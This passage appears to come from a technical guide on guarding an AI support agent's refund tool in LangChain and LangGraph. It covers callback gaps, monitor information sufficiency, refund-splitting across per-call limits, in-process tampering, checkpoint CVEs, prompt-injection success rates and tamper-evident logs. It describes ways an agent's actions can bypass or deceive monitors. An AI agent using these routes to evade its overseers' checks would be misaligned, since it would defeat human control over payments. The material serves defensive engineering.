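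The formula doesn't predict the measured numbers well. Wang estimates *p_d* at about 0.71 and derives a minimum attack success rate of 29% with halting on and close to 100% with it off. The pooled results were lower, at 10.8% and 48.3%. Several rounds of criticism give the program more than one chance to halt, and some attacks fail without any halt.

Many of the attacks that succeeded despite halting involved flags the program couldn't read. On the AgentDojo tasks, Grok-4 had a 47.3% attack success rate even with halting on, and 87% of those runs recorded no halt signal. Wang attributes this to hedged criticism that the parser couldn't interpret. In effect, the program failed open by treating an unreadable verdict as permission to continue. AgentTrust would have held the action for review. A team can avoid much of this by requiring the critic to answer in a fixed format and continuing only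 after an explicit "safe". However, a model that often hedges would then also stop more legitimate work.

The study is good evidence that an ignored flag gives little protection, but it doesn't show how many attacks a real gate would stop at the shop. In the study, the attacker could already write to the agent's plan, which a customer normally can't do. When the harmful instruction arrived in a tool's output instead, which is closer to the shop's situation, it succeeded only 1.8% of the time without halting and 0.9% with halting. Language models judged success by reading the final plans.

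The LangChain agent was also a simulation, based on the code of version 0.2.16. Wang found no built-in way for a safety flag to halt agents in that version, but LangChain now has middleware for this.

### Tests that a refusal stops the tool

A team can check all of this by breaking its own gate on purpose. AgentTrust's 13 regression tests are a useful model because they include a missing API key and deliberately broken components. However, the ones Yang lists don't include a judge that times out. The shop should also wait a few seconds after each run before counting the refunds in the provider's test account, to catch late ones.

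| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Request a $150 refund with everything working | One refund |
| Request a $500 refund without approval | No refund |
| Make the check raise an exception | No refund |
| Make the policy service return an empty or garbled answer | No refund |
| Make the policy service never answer | No refund, and the run ends within the time limit |
| Make the policy service wait five seconds and then refuse | No refund, before or after the answer |
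| Request two $150 refunds at once with a $200 daily limit, and repeat 100 times with a fresh total | One refund each time |
| Make the provider pay and then drop the connection | One refund, even if the agent tries again |

The $150 refund is the control, because a payment function that never worked would pass every test that expects no refund. The five-second test can expose callbacks that run in the background, which might go unnoticed if the check returned instantly. The parallel test needs many repetitions because the two requests won't always overlap.

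The team should run the tests with production settings, and again after every framework upgrade.

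## Does every action reach the monitor with enough information?

A check that reliably stops the refunds it rejects can still fail if some refunds never reach it. For example, if a custom graph node pays $500 by calling the payment function directly, no `on_tool_start` event fires and `RefundGate` never runs. The check can also fail if it receives the refund but not the facts it needs, such as which order the manager approved.

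### Actions that produce no callback event

LangChain notifies a handler only when LangChain's own code runs a component and has access to the request's handlers. The table lists actions a handler can miss because one of these conditions isn't met.

| Action | Remedy | Still a gap in current releases? |
|---|---|---|
| A child component runs, but the developer attached the handler to its parent at construction | Pass the handler with the request | Yes, by design |
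| A tool or custom step makes an asynchronous call to another component on Python 3.10 or older | Pass the request's configuration to the call, or upgrade Python | No, because current releases require Python 3.11 |
| Code calls a tool's function directly | Call the tool's `invoke` method instead | Yes |
| Code contacts a model without using LangChain | Use LangChain's version of the model, or record the traffic with a proxy | Yes |
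| A remote agent acts on a delegated task | Check the task before sending it, and keep credentials away from the remote agent | Yes |
| A tool's function does several things internally | Split it into separate tools, or monitor system calls | Yes |

LangChain chose the construction rule deliberately. When it redesigned its callbacks, web developers wanted a handler that followed a single request, for example to send progress updates to one customer's browser, so the redesign separated per-request handlers from those attached at construction. LangChain's *How to propagate callbacks constructor* warns that the construction rule can be confusing and recommends passing callbacks at run time.

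Handlers passed with the request can still fail to reach a nested agent. Suppose `issue_refund` calls a second agent, with its own tools, to check for fraud. LangGraph normally passes the request's handlers to that agent through Python's context variables, which hold separate values for each task. But according to LangChain, asynchronous tasks in Python versions before 3.11 don't support the context parameter this requires. In such a task, the fraud agent would run normally, but `RefundGate` would receive none of its tool calls.

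The same limitation can disable human approval. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* documents a plugin that runs LangGraph on a workflow platform. The documentation lists `interrupt()`, which can pause an agent for human approval, among the features that don't work before Python 3.11. The plugin still loads on older versions, with a warning.

The developer can fix the missing callbacks by passing the configuration explicitly:

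```python
@tool
async def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: Decimal,
                       config: RunnableConfig) -> str:
    """Refund a customer's order."""
    # config carries the request's callback handlers
    report = await fraud_agent.ainvoke(question(order_id), config)
    if not looks_safe(report):
        return "Refund not issued. An employee must review it."
    return await pay_refund(order_id, amount)
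```

LangChain has required Python 3.11 or later since version 1.5 of the main library and version 1.8 of the core library. A team that stays on Python 3.10 has to use earlier releases and pass the configuration explicitly. Code that starts its own threads also needs to pass the configuration explicitly, even on newer Python versions, because a new thread normally starts with an empty context.

Direct function calls are a monitoring gap because they bypass the tool object's `run` method (reproduced in Supermodel Tools), which triggers `on_tool_start`. Calls through the tool object are also worth testing when they happen inside another component. CodSpeed's *fix(core): ensure tool callbacks fire when tools run inside Runnables* (2025) lists a contributor's proposed change to make callbacks fire in that situation, but a team's version may not include it.

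Ferrando's own experiment with a Llama model had the model-client gap. The agent contacted the model through a plain web client, so the run produced no model events. The gate still worked because the guarded tools sent their own events. In the shop, a similar gap alone wouldn't release a refund, but an investigator would have no record of the model's reply.

Remote agents are harder to monitor. The shop might use the Agent2Agent protocol to delegate returns to a courier company's agent. AgenticRV could hold the outgoing task and record status updates, but it would receive no information about what happens inside the courier's system. In Ferrando's test of this protocol, AgenticRV forwarded a permitted message and blocked a rejected one before it left. The test used a simulated connection, so it shows that the shop can check what it delegates but doesn't show that the shop can control what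 the courier's agent does next.

Callbacks can also reveal less about the work inside a tool than a developer expects. *LangChain Callback Deep Dive*, a developer's blog post (janofsun, 2025), describes a document-search tool that LangChain seemed to report as a single tool run, with no separate tool event for the search. LangChain has an `on_retriever_start` event for document searches, so a handler that monitors access to data should implement that method too. Ordinary Python inside a tool fires no event, which is one reason most of the defences based on prompts and tool calls missed Joos and Pradel's malicious tools.

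### Monitors that read the output stream

Some monitors read the agent's output stream instead of registering a handler, but the stream can also omit output. If the shop puts its support agent inside a larger graph, LangChain omits the inner agent's tokens from the outer graph's message stream unless the developer sets `subgraphs=True`. A monitor could therefore work while the team tests the agent alone and stop receiving its messages in production. Developers also use the `nostream` tag to hide a model's internal work from customers, which removes that model's tokens from the stream the monitor reads.

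A stream can also include messages from other runs. *Parallel astream() on the same compiled graph leaks messages between streams*, a thread on LangChain's forum, describes this happening between simultaneous runs. A post in the thread attributes the problem to how LangChain passes its list of handlers to each new run. If this happened in the shop, a monitor could count one customer's refund against another customer's limit. The monitor would catch the mix-up if it checked the customer's account number in each event's metadata.

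The shop can test known gaps one by one, but it also needs a way to find unknown ones. It can compare the payment provider's records with the handler's. Once the shop excludes refunds that employees issued by hand, each remaining payment should have a matching `on_tool_start` event. A payment without one took a route the handler doesn't cover.

### What `on_tool_start` gives a handler

When the event does fire, the handler receives a limited set of arguments describing the call. Supermodel Tools lists most of them, and the `run` method adds the tool-call identifier.

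| Argument | Content for a $500 refund |
|---|---|
| `serialized` | The name and description of `issue_refund` |
| `input_str` | The order number and amount as text |
| `inputs` | The order number and amount as a dictionary |
| `run_id`, `parent_run_id` | Identifiers for this tool run and the run that started it |
| `tags`, `metadata` | Labels and facts that the application attached to the run |
| `tool_call_id` | The identifier of the model's request for this call |

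A handler shouldn't assume that all of these are present. LangChain's reference entry for the callback manager's *on_tool_start* method allows `serialized` to be `None`. `RefundGate` reads the tool's name from `serialized`, so it should refuse any call without a name.

LangChain also removes some arguments before it calls the handler. Developers can mark a tool's argument as injected, which means the application, not the model, supplies its value. Supermodel Tools reproduces the function that filters these arguments out of `inputs` and shows a test from LangChain's source code that applies it to a tool with injected state and context.

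This filtering keeps internal data out of logs, but it can also remove information a gate needs. Suppose the shop injects the logged-in customer's account number into `issue_refund` so that the model can't change it. The tool receives the number, but it is missing from the `inputs` passed to `RefundGate`, so the gate can't check a limit on that customer's refunds. The shop should also put the account number in the run's metadata.

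The event doesn't include the customer's complaint or the model's reply either. A handler that needs them has to save them from earlier events and match them to the current refund.

### Matching a refund to the model's request

For some time, LangChain didn't give handlers a reliable way to match a tool call in a model's reply to the run that executed it. Each tool call has its own identifier, and LangChain creates a separate `run_id` when the tool starts. The handler received the first in `on_llm_end` and the second in `on_tool_start`, but nothing connected them.

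Suppose a customer bought two identical mugs for $20 each in one order, and both arrived broken. The model's reply could contain two calls to `issue_refund` with the same order number and amount. The model provider labels these calls `call_a` and `call_b`. One payment succeeds and the other fails. The handler has two requests and two runs with identical arguments, so it can't tell whether `call_a` or `call_b` failed. The order of events doesn't show which one failed either, because the calls can run in parallel.

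The merged fix, listed by CodSpeed, forwards the identifier to `on_tool_start` in both synchronous and asynchronous runs. LangChain had already extracted the identifier from the request but hadn't passed it on. The early-2026 source code includes the fix. A related change on GitHub (2025) adds the identifier to events for failed tools, so a program can link an error to the call that caused it.

The identifier is optional. LangChain takes it from the model's tool call, so a refund may lack one if other code starts it with plain arguments. If the shop's agent is supposed to pay only refunds that the model requested, `RefundGate` can refuse any refund without an identifier.

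Callback handlers received the fix before some of the features built on them did. LangChain's `astream_events` method turns callbacks into a stream of events that a program can read. In the source code that Supermodel Tools reproduces, the component that produces this stream stores the tool call identifier but leaves it out of the event for a tool's start, an omission that a GitHub issue also reports. CodSpeed's *fix(core): include tool_call_id in on_tool_start and on_tool_end events* lists one attempt to correct this as closed, not merged. A monitor that needs the identifier should therefore use a callback handler, or test that the stream contains it.

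### When a monitor's information is sufficient

How much information a monitor needs depends on its rule. Ferrando gives an exact condition. Let *H* be the set of histories that can occur in the system, *obs*(*h*) what the monitor receives from history *h*, and *b*(*h*) the correct answer for that history. The monitor's information is sufficient if, for every pair of histories *h* and *h′* in *H*:

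*obs*(*h*) = *obs*(*h′*) implies *b*(*h*) = *b*(*h′*)

Ferrando proves that an exact monitor is possible if and only if any two histories that look the same to the monitor need the same answer. When this holds, the monitor can give each view the answer shared by all the histories that produce it. Otherwise, two histories that need different answers produce the same view, and any answer the monitor gives will be wrong for one of them.

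`RefundGate` fails this condition if it receives only refund requests. When the agent requests a $500 refund, the handler receives the same order number and amount whether or not a manager approved it. The handler can refuse the request in both cases, which is safe but blocks a legitimate refund, or allow it in both. Replacing the handler's code with a language model wouldn't help, because the input still wouldn't show whether a manager approved the refund.

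The monitor needs only enough facts to check the condition. If a refund requires a manager's approval, a single yes-or-no value for "a manager approved this refund" is enough, as long as trusted code sets it and ties it to the right order. The shop should leave out everything else, such as the manager's password and the full conversation, which also protects private data.

Removing events from the monitor's input to save processing time can break a rule that counts events. Suppose an approval is valid for the next six events, and the agent requests a refund seven events later. The monitor should refuse the refund. But if a developer has filtered out two routine events between the approval and the request, the monitor counts only five events and allows the refund. A rule that uses clock time would avoid this problem.

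### Approvals across LangGraph and MCP

Ferrando tested the condition with a variation of his incident-response test. The agent got approval through a local LangGraph tool and sent reports through an MCP tool, so the evidence and the action came from different systems. Each report needed an approval for its own incident. The application assigned an incident identifier before each run, and the calls inside the run inherited it.

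Ferrando used a script to run the same seven scenarios with each of three versions of the approval monitor's input, leaving everything else unchanged. The scenarios contained eight attempts to send a report, six unsafe and two safe. In some, the approval was missing, was for another incident or was only claimed in the report's text. Others used an unapproved destination or included a secret, which a second monitor checked.

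| What the approval monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP events, separated by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the incident identifier | 1 | 0 |
| Only MCP events, separated by incident | 0 | 2 |

Without the identifier, the monitor accepted an approval for incident A as permission to send a report about incident B, because it received the same sequence of approval and report as it would have if both had concerned A. When the monitor received only MCP events, it never received the approvals, so it refused both legitimate reports.

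The counts are too small to estimate an error rate, and Ferrando designed the scenarios to produce these differences. But the test shows that the same monitor can be too permissive or too strict depending on its input. The shop could test its own gate by having the manager approve a $500 refund on one order and then having the agent request $500 on another. If the second refund goes through, the gate isn't matching the approval to the order.

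### How permitted refunds add up to a violation

The refund policy has a similar weakness if the gate judges each call separately. If the shop intends the $200 limit to cover the total refunded on an order, the agent could exceed it by splitting a $500 refund into three refunds of less than $200 each.

| Request on the same order | Check on each amount | Check on the order's total |
|---|---|---|
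| $199 | Pays it | Pays it |
| $199 | Pays it | Holds it, because the total would be $398 |
| $102 | Pays it | Holds it, because the total would be $301 |
| **Paid without approval** | **$500** | **$199** |

A rule that looks only at the current call gives the same result however many times the agent repeats that call. If it allows one refund of *c* dollars, it also allows *n* of them, for a total of *n* × *c* dollars. Lowering the limit from $200 to $50 wouldn't fix this, because the agent could still refund $500 by making ten calls.

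In Ferrando's terms, the gate's information is insufficient. A request for $102 is acceptable if the shop has refunded nothing on the order, but not if it has already refunded $199, and the request looks the same in both cases. Besides the request, the gate needs only the amount refunded so far, not the whole trace.

That amount should come from the payment records rather than the handler's memory. The handler's memory would not include a refund that an employee issued by phone, and if the handler starts fresh with each conversation, it would not include yesterday's refunds either. The gate also has to update the total atomically, as with the daily limit.

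The shop still has to decide whether to total refunds by order or by customer. A total for each order prevents the agent from splitting one refund, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from claiming $199 on each of ten orders. A total for each customer would catch that, but it would also send an honest customer to a manager for returning two $150 items. The shop could use both, with a higher limit for the customer's total.

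### A monitor that reads only existing traces

A team could try to avoid these design decisions by running a general monitor on the traces its agent already produces. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested such a monitor on agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The monitor withheld an agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It also logged words that suggested uncertainty but didn't act on them. It used no language model and took about 7 microseconds per trace.

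With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers and reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same percentage of answers at random would have reduced that share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from the monitor's ability to identify wrong answers.

Even this small advantage disappeared under better scoring. The first figures came from a crude text comparison, so Gurram rescored 475 of the tasks with a program that checked the tool calls and the values in the answers. The monitor had withheld answers to 186 of these tasks. An unmonitored agent got 100 of those 186 wrong, fewer than the 130 or so expected in a random selection of the same size. Chance variation between runs could explain some of the difference. In the revised paper, Gurram withdraws an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucinations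 in every model that called tools.

#### What it caught and missed

The monitor's best rule was the one for repeated tool errors. By the original scoring, the unmonitored agent was wrong on 85% of the tasks this rule stopped, compared with 56% overall. The rule for unsupported numbers did badly, at 24%, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates.

The monitor almost entirely missed valid calls with the wrong argument. Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester. The error rule fired in 3.2% of altered runs and 3.5% of unaltered runs on the same tasks. When the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

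A refund on the wrong order would be just as hard to detect this way. The order exists, the amount is valid and the payment succeeds, so the trace contains no error. Gurram suggests comparing a call's arguments with the user's request. This separated altered runs from normal ones in a trial, but partly because of how the trial was built, so the idea is promising but unproven. The shop's check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer is a stronger safeguard.

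The monitor also missed agents that claimed a result without running any tool, because there was no tool output to compare with the answer. A simple rule found such claims in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. In the shop, a customer might read that a refund was on its way when the agent had never requested one. A callback handler can help because it can record whether `issue_refund` ran. The program can hold any message that promises a refund until the handler records a successful `on_tool_end` event for `issue_refund`.

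#### How the agent's harness changed the result

Much of the monitor's apparent value came from the harness, the code that prompts the model, reads its replies and runs its tools. Gurram's harness didn't show models which parameters the tools expected, so the models made many malformed calls for the monitor to catch. When Gurram provided this information, the error rule fired in only 2.7% of runs, and the monitor did worse than withholding at random.

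The harness also caused many of the invented results. If a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call. LangChain's `create_agent` should avoid this failure, because it runs any tool calls in a reply before it finishes.

Most of the models in the study are also several generations old, so the shop shouldn't expect the same error rates. It can run Gurram's comparison on its own agent by checking whether the refunds a monitor flags include more bad ones than a random sample of the same size.

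## Can a monitor be trusted inside the agent's own process?

A gate that receives every refund, with all the facts it needs, can still fail if other code in its process changes it. Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor was that nobody can tamper with it. Callback handlers, middleware and tool wrappers all run in the agent's process, so they meet that requirement only as long as no other code there tampers with them.

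### What a handler shares with the agent

An operating system normally prevents one process from changing another's memory, but Python has no such barrier between the modules of a single program. They all run in one interpreter, and each can import the others, read their variables and replace their functions. Programmers mark private names with a leading underscore, but Python doesn't enforce this convention. `RefundGate` is an ordinary Python object, so a hostile package in the same process could alter it.

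| What the handler shares | Risk to the gate | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Other code can read or change the gate | Run untrusted code in a separate process |
| Credentials and environment variables | Any package can read the payment key and pay refunds without the gate | Keep the payment key in a gateway |
| Installed packages | A malicious update has the same permissions as the gate | Pin versions and remove packages the agent doesn't need |
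| The framework | A flaw in LangChain or LangGraph can give an attacker control of the process | Upgrade, and limit who can supply the data it loads |

One advantage of sharing a process is that a crash stops the agent along with the gate, so the agent can't carry on unsupervised. But the crash also destroys any log records held only in memory.

A third-party monitor may itself be hostile code. AgenticRV can remove a customer's address from an event before passing it to a monitor, but Ferrando notes that this limits only what the monitor receives through AgenticRV's interface. A malicious monitor in the same process could look for the address elsewhere in memory.

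Moving `run_python` into a child process helps, but by default the child inherits its parent's environment variables, where many applications keep their API keys. It also usually runs under the same user account and can read the same files. The shop should start the child with an empty environment, a separate account and no network route to the payment provider.

### Inlined reference monitors

Computer scientists were studying how to protect a monitor inside the program it watches long before LangChain. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) puts the monitor there because switching between processes takes time and because an outside monitor receives only the events that cross the boundary, such as system calls. Many rules, such as the refund policy, are about operations within an application.

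The SASI tool rewrote a program's compiled code before the program ran. A policy's author wrote the policy as a security automaton, a set of states and the events each state permits. One example policy stopped a program from sending network messages after reading a file. The program starts in a state that permits both actions. Reading a file moves it to a second state, and an attempt to send a message from there halts the program. SASI inserted a copy of this check before every instruction, then simplified each copy for the instruction that followed. For example, an instruction that adds two numbers can't send a message, so SASI could remove the check before it.

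Schneider, Morrisett and Harper, in *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, divide such a monitor into three parts: the events it must check, the state it remembers, and the updates it makes when an event occurs. A refund gate has all three, since it checks refund requests, remembers approvals and totals, and either adds to the total or blocks the refund. But the gate lacks the trusted rewriter, which adds the checks when the program loads and keeps the program from interfering with them.

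According to Erlingsson and Schneider, an inlined monitor is safe only if the program can't do any of the following:

1. Change the variables that the monitor uses.
2. Get around the monitor's code.
3. Change its own code or cause other code to run, for example by loading it at run time, since this could defeat the first two protections.

#### How SASI met the conditions

For ordinary compiled programs, SASI relied on one compiler, gcc, whose output doesn't modify itself and jumps only to known places. SASI then added a check before every instruction that writes to memory or jumps elsewhere in the program.

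The argument that this works is a proof by contradiction. Suppose some instruction is the first to subvert the monitor. It must be a write or a jump, so SASI has placed a check directly before it. Nothing has subverted the monitor yet, so that check is intact and stops the instruction. No instruction can therefore be the first to subvert the monitor, which means that none can subvert it. The proof depends on the assumptions about gcc, so it wouldn't cover a program from another source that broke them.

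With this protection, three test programs took between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as long as their unmodified versions. Checking every memory access from a separate process would have been far slower, which was a strong reason for inlining in 1999. That reason is weaker for an agent that requests a refund every few seconds, because a call to a separate gateway adds little to the time the model takes.

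The Java version of SASI relied on the language's type rules to prevent a program from naming the monitor's variables or jumping past its code. A policy still had to forbid dynamic class loading, which brings in new code while the program runs, and reflection, which lets a program inspect and manipulate its own parts.

| Condition | SASI for Java | A LangChain callback handler |
|---|---|---|
| The program can't change the monitor's variables | Java's type rules prevent it | Python doesn't prevent it |
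| The program can't get around the monitor | Java's type rules prevent it | A direct call to the payment function gets around it |
| The program can't load or alter code | The policy has to forbid it | Python programs do both routinely |

Banning these features would be impractical in Python, because an `import` statement loads code at run time and LangChain inspects a function's parameters to work out a tool's schema. Vanoverberghe and Piessens found in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language* that even software that rewrites programs automatically has difficulty intercepting every relevant event in a modern object-oriented language. A LangChain developer has no such software and has to find every route to the payment function by hand.

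#### When the conditions hold anyway

Erlingsson and Schneider were protecting the monitor from a program they didn't trust. In a support agent with only `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`, the untrusted part is the model, provided the shop has written or reviewed all the code in the process. The model can only produce text and tool arguments, so a prompt injection can make it request a $5,000 refund but can't make it write to the gate's memory. `RefundGate` is then reasonably safe inside the agent's process. Adding `run_python` to the same process removes that protection, because the model can then write code that runs there.

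Moving the check to another process doesn't automatically make it small enough to verify, as Anderson required. An external gateway relies on the operating-system kernel beneath it, and Schneider and colleagues observed that kernels had long stopped being small and that the source code of Windows 2000 ran to millions of lines. A callback handler relies on the same kernel and also on Python, LangChain and every imported package, so the gateway still depends on much less code.

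Schneider and colleagues proved a limit that also applies wherever the monitor runs. A monitor that works by halting a run can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing later can undo it. Paying an unapproved refund is such a violation. The monitor cannot enforce "every customer eventually gets an answer," because an answer could still come however long a customer has waited.

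### Four flaws in LangChain and LangGraph

Even if the shop writes every tool itself, a flaw in the framework can let an attacker interfere with the process. Security researchers have reported four relevant flaws in LangChain and LangGraph since November 2025. Each has a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of security flaws.

| Flaw | Component | What an attacker needs | Possible consequence | Fixed in |
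|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44843 | `langchain-core` | An application that passes untrusted structured data to an affected method | LangChain builds objects with contents the attacker chose | 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` | A page or service that lets users name the fields for searching checkpoints | The attacker runs their own database queries | 3.0.1 |
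| CVE-2026-28277 | `langgraph` | Control of the saved checkpoint data | The attacker's code runs in the agent's process | 1.0.10, with a strict mode that is off by default |
| CVE-2026-27022 | `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis`, for JavaScript | Control of the terms for searching checkpoints | The attacker gets around access controls | 1.0.2 |

#### Untrusted objects in LangChain's run data

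Deserialisation means rebuilding an object from saved text or bytes. It is risky when an outsider can write the saved data, because the outsider then influences what the program builds. *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026), an advisory from PyPA, the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, describes older LangChain methods that deserialised the inputs and outputs of a run. These methods could rebuild objects of any type on LangChain's own trusted list, but not arbitrary Python objects.

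An application is exposed only if it accepts structured data such as JSON from outside, doesn't convert that data to a fixed form, passes it unchanged into LangChain's run data, and uses an affected method. A shop that converts each complaint to plain text before starting the agent is unlikely to be exposed.

A team could have exposed its application to this flaw by adding a monitor, because two of the three affected features, `astream_log()` and version 1 of `astream_events()`, stream events that a monitor might read. LangChain is deprecating both, along with the third, the chat-history feature `RunnableWithMessageHistory`. PyPA advises teams to upgrade and also move to newer methods.

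An attacker could also plant false messages in a saved chat history. The conversation given to a language-model judge might then include what looks like a system message permitting the refund. The false messages would not affect a gate that looks up the manager's approval in the shop's own records.

PyPA warns developers not to use LangChain's `load()` and `loads()` functions on chat messages or tool inputs. Recorded traces are full of these messages and inputs, so a tool that replays old runs through a new monitor should read the traces as plain JSON.

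#### The checkpoint flaws

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), published by the security company Check Point, describes the other three flaws, which all involve the checkpointers that save a LangGraph agent's state. Porat's team reported them to LangChain on 19 November 2025. LangChain released the first fix three weeks later and the last on 5 March 2026, before Check Point published the details in June.

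CVE-2025-67644 is an SQL injection flaw in the checkpointer for SQLite, a single-file database. SQL injection allows text from a user to become part of a database command. According to GitHub's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025), the flaw affects only custom servers that let untrusted users choose the names of the fields they search by, while letting them choose the values is safe. GitHub adds that users who can choose field names probably already have legitimate access to the database, so the flaw may not give them new privileges, although it can bypass filters that keep one customer's data from another.

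CVE-2026-28277 is a flaw in the LangGraph code that rebuilds objects from a saved checkpoint. GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) describes it as a way to worsen an existing break-in. Someone who can already write to the checkpoint store could use it to run code in the agent's process and read its secrets. GitHub rates the flaw as moderate and knows of no attacks that used it.

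Porat showed that the two flaws were more serious together. The SQL injection let an attacker control what the checkpointer loaded without having permission to write to the database, and the second flaw could turn that data into running code. This weakens GitHub's point about privileges, since a customer who is allowed to search a database shouldn't be able to run programs on the server. Fixing the SQL injection closes this route, but the second flaw still matters if an attacker gets write access some other way.

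The third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, affects a checkpointer for another database, Redis. Check Point describes it alongside the two Python flaws, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) lists it under LangGraph's JavaScript package and mentions only a bypass of access controls, not code execution. Version 1.0.2 may therefore not refer to the Python package for Redis.

Check Point puts LangGraph's downloads at about 46.5 million a month. The number of vulnerable servers can't be estimated from downloads alone, because an attack on the SQLite checkpointer only worked if users could control the filters in a history search. LangChain's own hosting service uses PostgreSQL instead of SQLite and was not affected.

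#### Effects on a monitor and its records

CVE-2026-28277 is the most serious of the four for a monitor, because code that runs in the agent's process can change the gate, read its credentials and write false log entries. The SQLite and Redis flaws don't change the gate on their own, but they can expose private conversations. The SQLite flaw also matters if the shop uses checkpoints as its audit record, because an investigator can't rely on records an attacker may have manipulated.

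Checkpoints also hold refunds that are waiting for a manager's approval. Someone who can write to the checkpoint store may be able to alter a paused refund without running any code. The payment step should therefore compare the order and amount with an approval stored elsewhere.

#### Why upgrading isn't enough

The fix for CVE-2026-28277 is partly optional. In strict mode, LangGraph rebuilds only types on an approved list. Strict mode is off by default, and LangGraph then warns about an unregistered type but still rebuilds it, according to LangChain's documentation. With `raise_error` at its default, the program likewise logs a problem and continues.

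A team turns strict mode on with an environment variable:

```bash
LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK=true
```

When the developer's code compiles a graph, LangGraph works out most of the approved list from the types the graph uses. According to GitHub, some checkpointers can't accept the list, in which case LangGraph may issue a warning and skip the restriction. A developer's own code for rebuilding objects can also bypass the restriction. The shop should test that a paused refund still resumes in strict mode, and consider the release failed if any warning about the list appears.

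Security scanners may also give misleading results. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, listed no known public patch in its entry for this flaw, although GitHub names version 1.0.10 as the fix. A team that relied on MITRE's entry could have concluded that there was no patch to install.

The same component has had other flaws of this type. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) describes an earlier code-execution flaw, fixed in version 3.0 of the `langgraph-checkpoint` package. PyPA's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) describes a later one, fixed in version 4.1.1, which also requires unauthorised changes to saved checkpoints. With three flaws in just over eight months, another is quite possible. LangChain's *jsonplus*, the component's reference entry, warns that anyone who can write directly to the checkpoint database may be able to trigger code execution. The shop should restrict write access to that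 database as carefully as it restricts the right to deploy new code.

### Trace data and tracing packages

A monitor can also create a security risk by exposing the data it collects. For the $500 refund, `on_chat_model_start` gives a handler the system prompt and the customer's complaint, which may include a name, an address and a description of a photograph. `on_tool_end` adds the order record. If code run by `run_python` prints its environment variables during debugging, the output may also contain an API key. A tracing handler often sends all this to another company, so an attacker who can't reach the shop's database might find much of the same data in the traces.

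The simplest protection is to send less. A tracing handler can keep only the fields an investigator will need:

```python
SAFE_FIELDS = {"order_id", "amount"}

def on_tool_start(self, serialized, input_str, *, run_id, inputs=None, **kwargs):
    kept = {k: v for k, v in (inputs or {}).items() if k in SAFE_FIELDS}
    self.outbox.put({"run_id": str(run_id), "arguments": kept})
```

The handler ignores `input_str` because it contains the same arguments in unfiltered form. A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones, since a new field stays out until somebody adds it to the list. The shop should filter outputs and error messages too, because a failed payment may return an error that includes the customer's details. This filter limits what the tracing company receives, but a hostile package in the agent's process can still read the original data.

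The tracing key needs the same care. If it can read old traces as well as write new ones, anyone who steals it from the agent's environment can also read past conversations. A write-only key is better where the tracing service offers one.

#### A flaw in the LangSmith SDK

The packages that connect an agent to a tracing service can have flaws unrelated to tracing. LangSmith's software development kit (SDK) also downloads prompts that developers have shared. These can include saved LangChain objects and model settings, which affect how the agent runs. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-45134*, older versions of the SDK treated a stranger's public prompt the same as one from the user's own organisation. LangChain fixed this in version 0.8.0 of the Python SDK and version 0.6.0 of the JavaScript SDK.

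The flaw affects only teams that download public prompts, not those that use the SDK just to send traces. But the new version doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over an account within the team's own organisation. PyPA (2026) advises teams to treat prompts as executable configuration and review them like code. The shop should also check whether its tracing handler's key can change prompts. If it can, a key created for monitoring could be used to alter the agent.

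Similar precautions apply to any tracing package, including Langfuse, and to LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many different models. Before installing one, a team can look up the exact version in an advisory database. It should repeat the search regularly because new advisories often cover old versions.

### What signed and hash-chained logs prove

Some monitoring products promise tamper-evident logs, usually with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding two texts with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. If *r*ᵢ is the record of event *i*, and *H* is the hash function, the log stores

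*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so changing a single record changes every fingerprint after it.

Suppose record 40 shows a $500 refund and someone changes it to $50. The record no longer matches its fingerprint, so an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the change. But an attacker who controls the whole log can recalculate that fingerprint and all the later ones, which makes the altered log consistent again. To catch this, the auditor needs a copy of a later record's fingerprint, made before the change and stored where the agent's process can't reach it.

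| What the attacker does | Chain stored only with the log | Latest fingerprint also stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an old record | Detected | Detected |
| Changes an old record and recalculates the chain | Missed | Detected, if the copy predates the change |
| Deletes the most recent records | Missed | Detected, if the copy covers them |
| Adds a false record after taking over the process | Missed | Missed |
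| Pays a refund without recording it | Missed | Missed |

A hash chain therefore can't show that a record was true when the process wrote it, or that the process recorded everything. The shop can find missing and false refund records by comparing the log with the payment provider's, which the agent's process can't edit.

Digital signatures have a similar limit. A signature proves that someone with the secret key approved a record. If the handler keeps the key in the agent's process, an attacker who takes over that process can sign anything. Moving the key to a separate signing service prevents theft, but the service will still sign false records if the compromised process submits them.

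#### Protecting records from before a break-in

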